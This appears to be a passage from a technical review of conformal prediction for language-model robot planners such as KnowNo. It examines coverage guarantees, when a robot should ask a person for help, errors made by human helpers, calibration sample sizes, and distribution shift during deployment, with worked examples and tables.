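Calibration scores each case as one minus the probability of its least probable acceptable option. With k acceptable options, that probability is at most 1/k, so the score is at least 1 − 1/k. Half of the 80 calibration cases had ambiguous instructions with two acceptable outcomes, and nearly all of these scored between 0.5 and 0.7. With a target of 0.85, the threshold is the 69th-lowest score, which falls in that range. If a kitchen had three equally suitable bowls, the threshold would have to be at least 0.67 for all three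 to enter the set. The experiments included no such cases.

### Results on the cup task

In the main hardware test, a robot arm followed 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions to place a cup in one of two bins. The baseline was an uncalibrated version of steering.

| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Motion policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Uncalibrated steering | 80% | 50% |
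| Calibrated steering with questions | 85% | 65% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

The average in the last row is 85 per cent, equal to the target. But each figure comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by five percentage points. The test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, though with newly sampled motions, so the results do not show how the method handles unfamiliar wording. In simulation, where calibration and test instructions were separate, the robot succeeded in 70 per cent of clear cases and 65 per cent of ambiguous ones after learning. It correctly asked for help in another 20 per cent of clear cases and 10 per cent of ambiguous ones.

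Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of time steps in which a person intervened. On the cup task, the share was 0.06 for their method and 0.10 for HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over at will. It was 0.16 for EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot requests help when several copies of its policy disagree. The copies can disagree about how to grasp a cup even if every grasp they propose would work, which helps explain EnsembleDAgger's higher share. On a harder block-insertion task, the shares were 0.05 for their method, 0.06 for HG-DAgger and 0.26 for EnsembleDAgger.

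These rates depend on how one counts effort. A question counts as one time step, however long the person takes to answer, which favours the method that asks questions. But the rate for HG-DAgger leaves out the effort of watching every run.

### When several options do not mean ambiguity

The rule in step 5 treats any set with more than one option as a sign of an ambiguous instruction. The coverage guarantee supports only part of this reading. With probability at least 1−ε, the set contains all the acceptable options. If coverage holds and the set has one member, that member is the only acceptable option, so the robot is right to execute it, or to request a correction if it is "none of the above". If the set has several members, some may be wrong, and coverage alone is not enough to tell why they were included.

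For the left-handed user above, asking a question is still a good first step. The set initially contains the right-hand hole and "none of the above". After the person answers "left", the new set should contain only "none of the above", so the robot requests a correction.

The rule works less well if the person has already asked for the left hole and the imagined image is too blurred to show whether the block went in. The set might contain "left hole" and "none of the above". The robot asks, the person repeats the instruction, and the scores barely change. Since the procedure continues until one option remains, the robot could keep asking. The robot may also ask when it could find the answer itself. If the person says "put the cup in the bin where it belongs", with one bin for clean cups and one for dirty ones, and the camera can't see inside the cup, both bins enter the set. The robot then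 interrupts the person, although a look from above would have shown whether the cup was clean.

Such mistakes were rare in the cup test, where the robot asked for unnecessary help in one of the 20 clear cases before learning. But the scenarios mainly varied how clear the instruction was and whether the robot could follow it. They did not test poor views as a separate cause, and only about a quarter of the clear cases lacked a suitable motion. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the imagined outcomes and their descriptions are correct, and they leave the world model's uncertainty to future work.

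### Looking again instead of asking

In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) let a vision-language model choose whether to move the camera, ask the user or select an object. They compared this with two robots that could only ask and one that guessed from the first image. They tested each of the four methods once in each of nine tabletop scenes, for a total of 36 trials.

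The robot that could look found the right object in all nine scenes. The robots that could only ask succeeded in seven and failed in the two where the requested medicine was outside the camera's view. In one of these, a robot asked the user to choose between two wrong boxes. Looking also improved the questions. With three medicines on the table, the robot that could look read the labels and asked about the medicines by name, so the user could answer that they wanted something for the stomach. The other robots used descriptions such as "the object on the right with a colorful pattern".

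In the five scenes where the object was visible but hard to identify, asking one question worked as well as looking. For two books with the same title, the robot that looked needed 16 new views to find the volume number, while each robot that asked needed one answer. The trials used no calibrated threshold, so they provide evidence that looking helps but no error rate for the choice between looking and asking.

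*When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes a simple rule for that choice: the robot inspects further if its object detector has low confidence and asks if several candidates look alike. The rule would wrongly have the robot ask about the two grey bowls, which look alike only from a distance. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists broader considerations: how much effort another observation would take, how likely it is to settle the question, and whether the robot could undo a wrong action.

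The first two considerations fit in one inequality. Let a look cost a, a question cost b, and p be the chance that the look settles the matter. Looking first, and asking only if that fails, costs a + (1−p)b on average. This is less than b when

a < p × b.

If looking takes 5 seconds and an interruption is as bad as a 30-second delay, the robot should look first whenever p, the probability that looking makes the question unnecessary, exceeds one sixth. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that no viewpoint reveals a closed interior or a material property that does not show on the surface. In those cases p is zero, and the robot would have to open the container, tap the bowl or ask.

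More views can also create false ambiguity. When Ding and colleagues removed the step that merges different views of the same object, their system's accuracy fell from 66 to 59 per cent, because it counted one object seen from two angles as two objects.

A designer can estimate p by trying each remedy on held-out scenarios and measuring how much the prediction sets shrink. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to use this reduction as a measure of information gained, up to errors from calibration and the model. The scores after a second look come from different inputs, so the designer has to calibrate them separately, with the robot following the same rule for when to look.

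## What the guarantee assumes about the person who helps

KnowNo's proof assumes that the person always answers correctly when the robot asks for help. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work.

### What the helper has to do

Coverage ensures that the right option is usually in the set. For the robot to take it, the person who helps must:

- be available, and reply while the scene still matches the robot's description;
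- understand the options;
- know the goal;
- pick the right option if it is listed, and name the missing step if the right option is "an option not listed here";
- halt the robot if the set lacks the right option.

Halting makes a failure less serious, since a robot that stops is better than one that puts a metal bowl in the microwave. It does not raise the guaranteed success rate, because every set without the right option already counts as a failure in the proof.

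But the helper can halt the robot only when it asks for help. In the kitchen trials, the robot acted alone in 33 per cent of decisions. If all the misses allowed by a 15 per cent failure level occurred in those decisions, about 45 per cent of the robot's unassisted actions would be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage can fall well below the target among cases selected by a data-dependent rule. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) found such a shortfall among predictions selected as confident because their intervals were short. That selection rule was modelled partly on KnowNo.

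In tasks with several steps and several acceptable answers, the helper must also choose the acceptable option that the planner ranks highest. Wang and colleagues use the same rule with their multi-robot planner and note that the robot must therefore show the user its scores. A designer could instead make a preference, such as having the yellow block first, part of the goal, so that only yellow is acceptable. The calibration labels would then have to record such preferences, and the prediction sets would probably grow.

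### The bound when some answers are wrong

With a fallible helper, the robot can choose wrongly in two ways. Either the set lacks the right option, or the set contains it, the robot asks, and the answer is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

success ≥ 1 − ε − P(robot asks, set is right, answer is wrong).

This needs no assumption about how the two kinds of error depend on each other. Let h be the help rate per decision, and let w be the share of questions the person answers wrongly among those whose set contains the right option. The last term is at most h × w. The kitchen robot has a help rate of 67 per cent. If w is 5 per cent, the term is at most 0.034, and the guaranteed rate of correct plans falls from 0.85 to about 0.82.

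A stricter target can make up for wrong answers, but it also makes the robot ask more questions. Suppose that lowering ε from 0.15 to 0.10 raises the help rate from 67 to 85 per cent. If 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, the bound rises from 0.82 to 0.86. If 30 per cent are wrong, it stays at about 0.65, because the errors in the additional answers cancel the gain in coverage.

In a longer episode, the probability of at least one wrong answer is at most w times the expected number of questions. The sorting robot asked for help at 58 per cent of steps, so an episode of three steps has 1.74 questions on average. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong (w = 0.05), the guarantee falls from 0.75 to about 0.66. At the same help rate, an episode of 20 steps has about 12 questions, and even if the errors were independent, 46 per cent of such episodes would include at least one wrong answer.

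The published success rates do not include this loss. Ren and colleagues simulated the person's food preferences and assumed faithful help, and ENCP's helper was an error-free simulator. Wang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that users answer faithfully.

### How well people choose from a prediction set

Most evidence about real people comes from labelling images and text. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. The three tasks were naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set calibrated to the same coverage as the top three.

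Conformal sets made people more accurate than top-three sets did in all three tasks, with medium effect sizes, but did not consistently make them faster. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller average size of conformal sets and to the information that their varying size conveys.

Accuracy could still be far below coverage. In the emotion task, the sets contained the right label about 92 per cent of the time, but participants chose it only 59 per cent of the time. In roughly a third of cases, then, participants chose a wrong label even though the set contained the right one. The model's top label was right 67 per cent of the time, so labelling automatically would have been more accurate than having people choose with the help of sets.

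Participants did best when the prediction set had one option and did worse as it grew. KnowNo acts on a single-option set without asking for help, so its helper sees only the larger sets that participants found harder.

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) require the expert to choose from the set. They then search for the failure level that gives the highest expert accuracy, since a larger set misses the right label less often but leaves a harder choice. When the set leaves out a label, their simulated expert chooses among the remaining labels in the same proportions as before. Suppose an expert who sees a plastic bowl calls it plastic 70 per cent of the time, ceramic 20 per cent and metal 10 per cent. If the set leaves out "ceramic", the simulated expert is right with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 0.88.

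*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested the restriction on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 images. One version of the system allowed only labels from the set, and the other added "Other", which let participants choose any label. The strict version gave better results. This finding is awkward for robots because "Other" resembles the helper's option to halt. Higher average accuracy can justify removing that option in an experiment, where a mislabelled image harms nobody, but a kitchen robot that forced its user to choose between two unsafe bowls would be hard to defend. Straitouri and colleagues say that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. A later analysis of the same data, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), examines the trade-off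 between average accuracy and harm to people who would have been right on their own.

None of these error rates transfers directly to a robot's user. The participants were guessing an answer that somebody else had fixed, whereas a person who asks for a bowl usually knows which one they want. But participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues had no time limit, trained on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after each response. Someone the robot interrupts while they are cooking has none of these advantages.

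### Helpers who know the answer and helpers who must judge

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated decision makers. An expert verifier always recognises the right label when it is in the prediction set, so the verifier's accuracy equals coverage. A random guesser picks each label in the set with equal probability. KnowNo's proof assumes that the person who helps is an expert verifier. If a random guesser answered the kitchen robot's questions and every set had two options, the bound would fall to about 0.52, whereas the robot that never asked for help chose the right plan 62 per cent of the time.

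People who clarify their own instructions are probably close to the verifier the guarantee assumes. But a remote operator, or a relative who did not hear the conversation, has to judge which answer is right. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a prediction set is undefined for such a helper, even one who only wants the lowest average loss, because the set does not show how likely each member is. A helper who already knew how the scene relates to the right answer would learn nothing from the set.

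Hullman and colleagues therefore describe several strategies that people might follow. One is to check a prior opinion against the set. Suppose an operator gives the plastic bowl a probability of 1/2, the ceramic bowl 1/3 and the steel bowl 1/6, then sees a set containing only the ceramic and steel bowls at a 95 per cent coverage target. The operator might divide 0.95 between those two in proportion to the prior and leave 0.05 for plastic, which gives 0.63 for ceramic and 0.32 for steel. This treats average coverage as if it applied to this particular set, and it could lead the operator to discount good private evidence, such as having just heard the user mention the plastic bowl.

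Hullman and colleagues take from earlier work a rule for a helper who cares only about the worst case. The helper chooses the action whose worst outcome over the members of the set is least bad. Under this rule, an operator who can't tell which bowl is steel would halt the robot if a delay is less bad than a fire. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives a rule for expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee. Both rules need the designer or helper to state how bad each mistake would be, which KnowNo's procedure does not require.

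### Wording the question and understanding the reply

A person who knows the goal may still give a useless answer to a poor question. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) builds questions around one visual attribute. The software chooses the attribute with the highest information gain, which is the expected drop in entropy once the person answers. If three equally likely books are the same size but one is red, one orange and one white, a question about colour removes all 1.58 bits of uncertainty and a question about size removes none.

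When attributes tie, the robot asks about the one that people remember best. In a survey of 1,200 people, printed text and colour ranked high for most kinds of object, while material and size ranked low. For cups, colour had a mean rank of 1.45 and material 3.19. If bowls are similar, "the white one or the silver one?" may be an easier question than "the plastic one or the metal one?", although material determines which bowl can go in the microwave.

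Terashima and colleagues tested three kinds of question with online participants, using a dataset of 120 scenes.

| How the software chose the question | Object identified | Mean rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice by the vision-language model | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| One attribute, chosen by the model | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| One attribute, chosen by information gain and memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |

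In the middle row, people found the questions easier, but their answers identified the object less often. The model sometimes asked "Which color book would you like?" without naming the colours, or listed objects instead of an attribute.

These failures include wrong answers from people and replies that the model misread. Both count toward w because the robot ends up with the wrong object either way. If the kitchen robot's questions failed as often as those in the last row, its bound would be about 0.77. At the middle row's rate, it would be about 0.67. The test used photographs, a single question and error-free object detection, so a live robot could do worse, or could recover by asking again.

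Pathak and Krishna (2026) isolated the problem of misread replies in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* In their simulation, a robot arm fails at a task, asks a scripted helper for the cause and then chooses a repair. When the replies used the wording in the robot's own list of causes, two of the four vision-language models in this test reached accuracies of 0.79 and 0.77. When the same information came in everyday words, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", their accuracies fell to 0.54 and 0.48. The other two models held roughly steady. KnowNo could misread replies in the same way when it turns its options into an ordinary question. Having the person tap an option on a screen would avoid this, but would be somewhat less convenient.

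### When a question is worth its cost

KnowNo asks whenever the set does not have exactly one member, whatever the interruption costs. Pathak and Krishna start from costs instead. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 including the later correction, and a question costs 3. Their scripted helper names the true cause 80 per cent of the time, gives a vague reply 15 per cent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time. After a vague reply, the robot acts on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

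acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Asking has a lower expected loss than acting when p is below about 0.59. At p = 0.4, the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting, so the robot should ask. At p = 0.8, it is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting, so the robot should act. If a question adds a loss of 1 unit, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

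Pathak and Krishna tested six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and none sensibly adjusted how often it asked as the cost of a question rose from 1 to 10. Several asked almost every time even at the highest cost. Larger models may behave differently. Pathak and Krishna recommend deciding when to ask based on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence. This minimises average cost but does not guarantee a success rate. A designer who wants both could use the conformal threshold for the guarantee and the cost comparison to check whether the resulting questions are worth asking.

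The scene can also change while the robot waits for a reply. If someone moves the plastic bowl, "the left one" may now mean the metal bowl. The robot should therefore look again before it acts on a late reply.

Fatigue is harder to assess. Participants in the study by Cresswell and colleagues gave about 70 answers each, which is little evidence about someone who lives with a robot for months. If answers get worse as questions become more frequent, a stricter target can weaken the guarantee. In the earlier example, lowering ε to 0.10 raised the help rate to 85 per cent. If the additional questions also raised the share of wrong answers from 5 to 12 per cent, the bound would be 0.80, down from 0.82.

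### Help from other robots

In Wang and colleagues' multi-robot planner, the robots choose their actions one at a time, and each robot sees the earlier choices. If a robot's prediction set contains several actions, the team first replans the current step with the robots choosing in a different order. After W unsuccessful attempts, the robot asks a person.

Wang and colleagues describe a team of three simulated robots that had to fetch a water bottle from a closed fridge. The first robot's prediction set contained going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When the second robot chose first instead, its set contained only the useful action, going to the fridge. The researchers tried one reordering in each of five scenarios, which they picked because those scenarios had produced larger sets. After reordering, two of the five produced sets with only one action.

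The teammates used the same language model and had no extra information about the user's goal. A new order therefore changes the prompt slightly and gives the planner another try, but a person can supply the missing fact.

Coverage is doubtful if the robots retry with new random orders until the set has one member. Wang and colleagues argue that it holds, because the calibration sequences can also use randomly chosen orders, so a new random order comes from the same distribution. This would be enough if the robots chose an order without looking at the resulting sets. But they keep an order only if its sets have one member, and the calibration does not include that selection. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, show that choosing the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate coverage.

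An invented example shows how. Suppose that, for any given order, a one-step mission has these outcomes:

- in 60 per cent of scenarios, the set contains only the right action;
- in 10 per cent, it contains only a wrong action;
- in 30 per cent, it contains two actions, one of them right.

Coverage is 90 per cent, and a reliable person would resolve every two-action set correctly, so asking at once would lead to the right action in 90 per cent of scenarios. If the team instead tries a second order in the scenarios with two-action sets, and its result is independent of the first, another 3 per cent of scenarios end with a single wrong action and coverage falls to 87 per cent. With unlimited retries, it falls to 60/70, or about 86 per cent.

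The main experiments do not test this, because Wang and colleagues set W to zero to limit the number of model calls. With GPT-3.5 and a 90 per cent target, the planner produced correct plans in 94.6 per cent of missions and asked for help with 4.4 per cent of decisions.

Hegazy and colleagues propose a selection method that keeps the guarantee by preserving coverage for the chosen set. For a one-step mission with a fixed list of orders, a designer could instead score each calibration scenario under every order and keep the highest score. With probability at least 1−ε, the sets for all the orders would then contain the right actions, so the robots could use any of the orders. This raises the threshold, which makes single-element sets rarer and could cancel the benefit of retrying.

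## What the guarantee assumes about the calibration tasks

A robot can miss its target success rate if the tasks it meets in use differ from those in its calibration set, even if its helper never makes a mistake. The proof assumes that both sets of tasks come from the same distribution of scenarios, which determines how often each combination of environment, instruction and goal occurs. Ren and colleagues don't need to know this distribution, but they need to draw independent scenarios from it. For a home robot, someone must first decide whose tasks the distribution should describe.

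### Whose tasks the calibration set represents

KnowNo's scenarios came from lists and templates that the researchers wrote. In simulation, a program filled in a sentence template at random and then swapped some words for vaguer ones. For the sorting task, it drew three of 28 toy foods, always including at least one that the simulated person liked and one they disliked. For the kitchen, it drew from 18 objects and seven types of instruction, all equally likely, and GPT-4 wrote the more inventive requests. Each calibration set had 400 scenarios.

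The kitchen robot's 85 per cent target applies to this mixture of seven task types. One type consists of unsafe requests, such as one to put a bowl on the stove when one of the bowls is plastic. In real kitchens, probably far fewer than one in seven requests are unsafe.

Labelling 400 multi-step examples took four hours, or 36 seconds each. It was quick partly because the program that generated each scenario also generated the goal. A home robot has to learn the goal from its user. Ren and colleagues envisage an initial phase in which the person states their true intentions while the robot collects data. At ten instructions a day, collecting 400 examples would take 40 days, and the user would have to explain even the clear instructions.

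Data from one household support a guarantee only for that household. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) makes a similar distinction between known and new people when each person is measured repeatedly. To predict a new measurement on a known person, one can calibrate on that person's data alone. For a new person, pooling the measurements on others breaks exchangeability, just as pooling steps from different episodes does.

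A manufacturer could instead collect one task from each of 400 homes. The guarantee would then hold for a random task in a random new home, though coverage could differ between homes. Collecting 20 tasks from each of 20 homes would be easier, but the threshold would depend heavily on which homes took part. Lee and colleagues call the choice between more groups (here, homes) and more measurements per group an important open question. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a few observations from the new group are available. This would suit a robot that labels a handful of tasks on its first day in a home.

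### What 85 per cent can mean

Once the population is settled, a target of 85 per cent can still refer to three different guarantees:

- **Average over calibration sets.** This is the marginal coverage that ordinary split conformal prediction provides.
- **One fixed calibration set.** With high confidence, the threshold this robot actually uses covers at least 85 per cent of new tasks.
- **Each type of task.** Coverage is at least 85 per cent among unsafe requests, among clear requests, and so on.

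The average guarantee and the fixed-set guarantee differ because of luck in drawing the calibration cases. The size of this difference is known exactly when the cases are independent and their scores have no ties. For each calibration score, some share of new tasks would score no higher, and these N shares behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robot's true coverage is the k-th smallest share, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and N+1−k. Its mean is k/(N+1), as in the original proof.

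The chance that true coverage falls below some level c is the chance that at least k of the N numbers lie below c:

P(coverage < c) = P(Binomial(N, c) ≥ k).

In the example with twenty kitchen scenarios, k is 18 and the average coverage is 0.857, but there is a 40 per cent chance that true coverage is below 0.85 and a 9 per cent chance that it is below 0.75. With 400 scenarios and k = 341, coverage typically varies by only 1.8 percentage points, but nearly half of all calibration sets would put coverage slightly below the robot's target.

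Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating at a stricter level, chosen so that at most 1 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below the target. For N = 400 and a target of 85 per cent, the chance of falling short is about 1.3 per cent at rank 356 and 0.8 per cent at rank 357. The threshold is therefore the 357th-lowest score, and average coverage is 357/401, or 89 per cent. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

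| Calibration cases | Rank for 85% on average | Typical variation in coverage | Rank for 85% with 99% confidence | Average coverage at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 26 | 6.1 points | 29 | 97% |
| 100 | 86 | 3.5 points | 94 | 93% |
| 400 | 341 | 1.8 points | 357 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 851 | 1.1 points | 877 | 88% |

No finite threshold gives this assurance with fewer than 29 calibration cases, whereas the average guarantee needs only six. The added confidence also makes the prediction sets larger, so the robot asks more questions, but this effect shrinks as the calibration set grows. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases as a rough guideline, which typically keeps coverage between 88 and 92 per cent for a 90 per cent target.

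Robot experiments often have far fewer calibration cases. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the same Beta distribution for coverage. It uses 500 calibration cases for a simple car model, 100 for picking up blocks and 30 for a Jenga task with ε = 0.10. With 30 independent cases, there is about a 4 per cent chance that true coverage is below 80 per cent.

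### One threshold for many deployments

Robots normally keep one threshold for a long time, and a manufacturer might copy it to a thousand machines. Every prediction then depends on the same random calibration sample. Balinsky and Balinsky (2025), in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, warn that such reuse can compromise the average guarantee. They propose a threshold based on the mean calibration score plus a safety margin. In their test, 5,000 calibration images gave about 98 per cent confidence in 80 per cent coverage. However, the image classifier's top label alone was right 86 per cent of the time, which exceeds that coverage target, yet 17 per cent of the sets had more than one label. When the calibration cases are independent, the Beta correction gives a similar assurance and is less conservative.

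Running more tasks does not average out a poor calibration draw. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of the share of tasks covered in a batch that uses one calibration set. With 400 calibration tasks and an 85 per cent target, that share typically varies by 5.3 percentage points over 50 tasks and by 1.8 over 10,000. Almost all of the variation that remains at 10,000 tasks comes from the calibration draw.

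Tasks in one home also depend on one another. If someone asks for the bowl in the microwave every morning, and the right step scores above the threshold in that kitchen, the robot can fail every morning. An overall failure rate of 15 per cent could mean that every robot fails at 15 per cent of its requests, or that 15 per cent of robots fail at all of theirs. An owner experiences the failure rate in their own home. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) treats coverage of a single new case and the share covered over a whole test set as separate goals when data are dependent.

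### Failures concentrated in one type of task

Neither the average guarantee nor the fixed-set guarantee controls which tasks the failures occur in. Suppose 90 per cent of tasks are easy, and in these the planner gives the right step a probability of 0.99. In the other 10 per cent, which are hard, it gives the right step 0.01 and a wrong one 0.99. A calibration set of 400 with 40 hard tasks then has 360 scores of 0.01 and 40 scores of 0.99. At an 85 per cent target, the 341st smallest score, which sets the threshold, is 0.01, so the robot always acts on its top option. That option is wrong in every hard task, so coverage on the hard tasks is zero even though overall coverage is 90 per cent, above the target.

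Using the stricter rank of 357 makes no difference, because the score at that rank is also 0.01. More data would not help either. If the hard tasks are the ones with a metal bowl, the robot meets its target even though it puts metal in the microwave in every one of those tasks.

A designer can prevent this by calibrating each type separately, a procedure called Mondrian conformal prediction. The threshold for the hard type would then be 0.99, so the robot would ask. But the robot must be able to identify a request's type before it has the correct answer. It could group requests by whether they involve a heating appliance, but not by whether the planner gets them wrong. Separate calibration also takes more labelling: giving each of KnowNo's seven kitchen types its own 400 examples would take 2,800 labels, or about ten and a half hours at the single-step rate.

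In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) tried this in simulation with a vision-language-action model that proposed several motions for picking up groceries. The robot executed the best one only if a trained predictor rated its risk of excessive force below a threshold. They wanted at most 5 per cent of executed motions to be unsafe. With one threshold for all ten tasks, the ketchup task met this limit in only 71 per cent of repeated data splits. With a separate threshold for each task, the worst task met it in 93 per cent of splits, but the share of decisions the robot executed fell from 80 to 74 per cent, and task success fell from 71 to 69 per cent.

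These measurements are better evidence than the accompanying theorem, which is about the share of executed decisions that are unsafe. The threshold rule instead limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot executes 80 per cent of its decisions, a 5 per cent limit on that share allows up to 6.25 per cent of executed decisions to be unsafe.

Separate thresholds are already common for alarms that detect failing policies. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets one for each task. Steps within a task can also be grouped into types, since *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports overconfidence at late steps.

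### What changes once the robot is in use

Failures hidden by an average become visible when the mix of tasks changes. If hard tasks rise from 10 to 30 per cent of all tasks in the example above, overall coverage drops from 90 to 70 per cent, even though coverage within each type stays the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this effect by changing the mix of diagnoses in a test set.

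The scenario distribution can change in many other ways. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing conditions, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons conformal guarantees do not strictly hold for deployed robots. The main causes for a household planner, and the remedies that seem to fit them, are as follows.

| Change | Example | Remedy | Price |
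|---|---|---|---|
| New room | Dim light confuses the object detector | Recalibrate in that room | New labels |
| New objects | A copper bowl, absent from the calibration set | Recalibrate with such objects, and ask about them until then | New labels and more questions |
| New user | "The bowl" now means the ceramic one | Group by user | Separate labels for each user |
| Season | More requests for cold drinks | Reweight the old cases | Less precision, and the new mix must be known |
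| Updated model or prompt | The same kitchen gets different scores | Run the new planner on stored scenarios and recalibrate | Computation and some relabelling |
| User learns clearer phrasing | "The plastic bowl" instead of "the bowl" | Recalibrate occasionally or adjust online | Some needless questions until then |
| User delegates only tasks that seem to go well | The robot gets the tasks it does without asking | Recalibrate on delegated tasks | Someone must check the robot's unassisted work |

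Some of these changes are harmless. When a user learns to speak clearly, the planner's scores improve, so coverage rises and an old threshold only lets in more options than necessary. Delegation is more worrying, because a robot that acts without asking can look reliable while it is wrong. Robots can also cause a shift by changing their own behaviour, as they do when they update their safety margins in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

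A model update is probably the easiest change to deal with. The stored scenes and goals can be reused, and someone only has to mark which of the new planner's options matches each goal. Skipping this step can make the safety limit less reliable. When Singh and colleagues applied a risk predictor trained on one policy to a different policy, the safety limit held in 42 per cent of splits, compared with 84 per cent after calibration for the new policy.

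### Reweighting old cases

Reweighting needs no new labels. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) summarises the standard method. Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in calibration),

and the threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. Suppose half the calibration instructions are ambiguous, but 80 per cent are in a particular home. Ambiguous cases then get a weight of 1.6 and clear ones 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², the 400 weighted cases are about as informative as 294 unweighted ones.

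Reweighting works only if the right answer for a given scene and instruction stays the same. It therefore suits a change of season better than a change of user, which can change the right answer. It can't help with an object that never appeared in calibration, because there is no calibration case with that object to weight more heavily. Estimating the weights also weakens the guarantee. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026), which applies reweighting to recorded trajectories, describes the resulting threshold as an approximation.

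Reweighting can also make a robot less careful about rare dangers. About 57 of the 400 KnowNo kitchen scenarios are unsafe requests. For a home where only 2 per cent of requests are unsafe, reweighting would make those 57 scenarios count as 8. The threshold would then depend almost entirely on everyday requests. A designer who worries about fires should keep a separate threshold for unsafe requests.

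### Limiting the damage without new labels

A designer who can bound the shift in distribution can also bound the loss of coverage. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) states that coverage falls by at most ρ if the new distribution is within total variation distance ρ of the old one. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If 5 per cent of requests are of an entirely new kind and the rest are unchanged, ρ is at most 0.05, and a guarantee of 85 per cent falls to 80 per cent. The guarantee for a fixed calibration set also falls by at most ρ.

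The difficulty is knowing ρ. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that exchangeability is hard to verify, and show how to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabelled data gathered during use. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate with the classifier's own labels, partly randomised where it is unsure. On image datasets, this recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The method looks risky for a language-model planner, which would label the metal bowl as correct whenever it was confidently wrong about it.

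In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) adapt the threshold for motion planning to a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce calibration scores for each value of that quantity, then add a margin for the model's errors. In a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, they tested ten environments that differed more and more from the original. When the robot planned its whole route in advance, the original environment's threshold led to frequent safety violations. The adapted thresholds with the margin kept coverage at the 90 per cent target and safety near perfect in all ten environments. Without the margin, the adapted thresholds still led to some violations.

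Replanning after every step prevented many collisions even where coverage had failed, so a safe run is weak evidence that the calibration is still valid. The method needs some data from the new conditions, or similar ones, to set the margin. Generating 500 to 1,000 scores at each step also raised the planning time from 42 milliseconds to just under half a second.

### How calibrated robots do on new tasks

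Results outside the calibration tasks have been mixed. ENCP missed its target in most tests in unseen buildings, but *CoFineLLM* reports robust behaviour in hardware tests with tasks and environments unlike those used for fine-tuning and calibration.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested alarms that signal when a robot's policy is failing. They calibrated the alarm thresholds in 14 runs on simulated manipulation tasks, dividing the data differently each time. On familiar tasks, ordinary conformal thresholds kept false alarms within the chosen limit in 57 to 71 per cent of runs, depending on the limit. This is about what the guarantee allows, because it holds only on average over calibration sets, and nearly half of those sets can produce a threshold that gives too many false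 alarms. On unseen tasks, the thresholds kept false alarms within the limit in at most 21 per cent of runs.

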